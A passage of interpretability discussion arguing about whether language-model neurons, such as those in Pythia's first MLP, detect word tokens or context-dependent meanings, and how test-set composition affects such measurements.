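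An average that changes gradually with depth could still come from two distinct kinds of neuron, one that ignores context and one that depends on it, in changing proportions. Randomly chosen neurons carry some information about a word's sense, which counts against a sharp division, but a probe on a group of neurons doesn't show what each one does. Some differences are also all-or-nothing. For example, no neuron in Pythia's first MLP is sensitive to context at all.

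The intermediate view is much less convincing for abstract properties of a passage. "Penguin" nearly always means the bird, so a feature that detects the word comes close to detecting the concept. But "Let's break down" can introduce a proof or a recipe. A feature that fires on the phrase in both cases carries no information about which one follows, so it isn't even a weak reasoning feature.

Where the difference between meaning and token association is a matter of degree, one can measure it, but the result depends on the test set. Suppose that 90 of 100 passages about penguins use the word "penguin" and 10 only describe the bird. A neuron that detects only the word would respond to 90% of these passages, but to 50% if half of them were descriptions. For a bottleneck claim, the passages without the word are the most informative, because they show whether the concept can reach the output when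 the neuron does not respond.
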